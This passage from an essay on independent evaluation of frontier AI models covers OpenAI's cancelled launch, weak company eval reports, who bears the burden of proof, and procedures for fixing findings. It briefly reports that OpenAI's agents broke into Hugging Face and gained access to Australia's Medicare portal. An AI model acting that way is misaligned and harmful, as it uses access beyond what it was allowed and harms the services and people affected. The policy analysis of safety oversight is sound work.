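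The decision also came from OpenAI's internal tests, so the Belfer study wouldn't have counted it as a response to outsiders even if it had happened earlier. It does support the objection that companies may do more than they announce, since OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. But if internal standards can stop a release without the public hearing about it, a company can also lower those standards unannounced.

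A published threshold did affect GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's release to do more safety testing after deciding that its hacking skills might reach the "Critical" level. OpenAI then gave a limited set of organisations access before ordinary customers, and kept the most powerful hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. This delay and these restrictions were milder than the effect of an unpublished standard, which stopped a release completely.

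One cancelled launch doesn't show that OpenAI regularly acts on evaluation findings. The company was under unusual pressure that month, because its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face and gained access to Australia's Medicare portal, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. OpenAI may also have lost fairly little by cancelling. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, so it soon had another model to offer. A harder test would be a model that failed when a rival was ahead and no replacement was nearly ready.

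### Test reports that don't support their conclusions

In most decisions, a company concludes that its model is safe enough and publishes a report explaining why. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined such reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The main complaint is that the companies reported that their models did well on dangerous tasks, then concluded that the danger was limited without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

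OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and did well on the fourth. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain why these scores put o3 just below that threshold or which scores would have put it above. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the company's own threshold, but mostly didn't explain what the pass marks on individual tests meant or which tests led to this conclusion.

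Stein-Perlman also found signs that companies had underestimated their models:

- On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, whereas METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the two scores weren't directly comparable.
- Google DeepMind at first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research. When it recalculated the result to allow the model several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

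In the second example, if the threshold had been 0.5, the same model would have scored far below it under one scoring rule and far above it under the other.

Reed and colleagues found a similar gap, but they examined many of the same reports from spring 2025, so the two analyses don't amount to evidence about the whole industry. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* adds that companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards. Policymakers need both results, because tests with safeguards indicate what ordinary users can get from a model, and tests without them indicate what a criminal could get after stealing the model or bypassing its safeguards.

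Companies have some reasonable replies. A company may have an argument but leave it out of its report because details of a biological test could help someone plan an attack. High test scores can also exaggerate how useful a model would be in practice, since many tests don't require it to keep track of a long project or learn from earlier failures. A company may therefore be right to demand a very high score before declaring a model dangerous. A conclusion can also be true even when the argument for it is poor. METR, for example, rejected Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 but agreed that the risk was very low.

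None of these replies explains why a company couldn't publish the score at which it would change its conclusion about a model. A sentence such as "we would treat the model as dangerous if it beat experts on five of these six tests" would give an attacker almost no help, and it would let an outsider repeat the test and interpret the result. The companies' own reports are often the only public account of a model's most dangerous abilities, so governments that want to act on those reports need them to include at least this score.

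### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence have a more basic objection to both kinds of criterion. They argue that evaluators assume a company may carry on until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public even though the developer creates the danger. Since leading experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, these campaigners think developers should have to prove that it won't before continuing.

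Critics also argue that testing achieves little unless a law requires someone to act on the results, and that it takes money and attention away from campaigns for such a law. In their view, evaluators may even make things worse, because a report that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may reassure politicians who ought to be preparing for the next model.

The burden of proof can matter more than who chose the limit. Suppose a limit allows a model to succeed in at most 10% of attempts at a certain attack. An evaluator runs 20 attempts and the model succeeds once, or 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 24%, so the true rate could be above or below the limit.

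| Rule | Result after one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| The evaluator must show that the model exceeds 10% | The company may release it |
| The developer must show that the model stays below 10% | The company must wait |

The verdicts would be the same whether the 10% threshold came from the developer's framework or from a statute. Who has the burden of proof also affects who benefits from a weak test. A small, inconclusive test helps the developer if the evaluator has to prove danger, but a developer that has to prove safety has a reason to pay for a larger test. With ten successes in 200 attempts, the success rate would still be 5%, but the interval would narrow to about 3% to 9% and the company could go ahead.

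One reply to the campaigners is that the law, not evaluators, put the burden of proof on the public. In most countries a new product is legal until lawmakers restrict it, so people who want restrictions have to make a case for them, and test results help them do that. US drug law developed this way. Since 1962, manufacturers have had to prove that a drug works, as well as that it is safe, before selling it. Congress passed that requirement after a public scandal, building on weaker laws and an existing agency.

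A stricter law would also need evaluators. A government that wanted developers to prove their models safe would need tests, people to run them and some experience of how the tests go wrong. Making an existing practice compulsory is much easier than creating one during a crisis. The EU, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier AI, so the claim that no binding rules exist is out of date, but none of these laws makes developers prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

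Developers' own frameworks can also shift some of the burden of proof to developers. When Anthropic publishes a risk report, it has to argue that its models are safe enough, and METR can reject that argument without proving that the models are dangerous. This is an advantage of reviewing a developer's claims, but it matters little if a rejection has no consequences. Opus 4.6 was already on the market when METR found the case for it inadequate.

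The campaigners' proposal also has a problem. Tests can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so a developer required to rule out every catastrophe beyond doubt could never release anything. People who want a ban would accept that result, but everyone else needs a lower standard of proof, such as strong evidence that a specified risk is below a specified limit. Somebody then has to choose the limit, which brings back the dispute about whose criterion to use.

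### Following a finding to a fix

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend borrowing those industries' formal procedures for getting access, responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. These procedures would help whether evaluators test against developers' own thresholds or independently defined harms, because the company would have to respond to any breach an evaluator reported.

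*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that, after an adverse finding, the company document what it did in response and why, and send this account to the evaluator and to the public body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the model in the settings where people use it and check whether the fix had made anything else worse. For example, a new filter might block one kind of request for hacking help but also cause the model to refuse legitimate security work.

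The company and the oversight body would both receive the full report, including confidential material, so an official would know about fixes even if they were never announced publicly. Evaluators would also share anonymous results about recurring failures. But outsiders could not use anonymous results to repeat the Belfer study, which could count only findings about models or developers it could identify.

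Charnock and colleagues want the evaluator's findings and reasoning published alongside the developer's response, so that readers can judge whether a promised fix is adequate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is a partial precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for the report and let METR publish it without their approval, although it doesn't mark each place where supporting context was removed.

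A company should also be allowed to respond that the evaluator is wrong. Some findings will come from faulty tests, and a rule that counted only mitigations as responses would push companies to add pointless safeguards. If the company disputed a result, the evaluator could rerun the test in light of its objections and publish both sets of scores. If the threshold is the developer's own, its framework should already specify what happens when the second result is still too high. A government that sets its own limit has to specify this in law, including who may keep the model off the market during the dispute.
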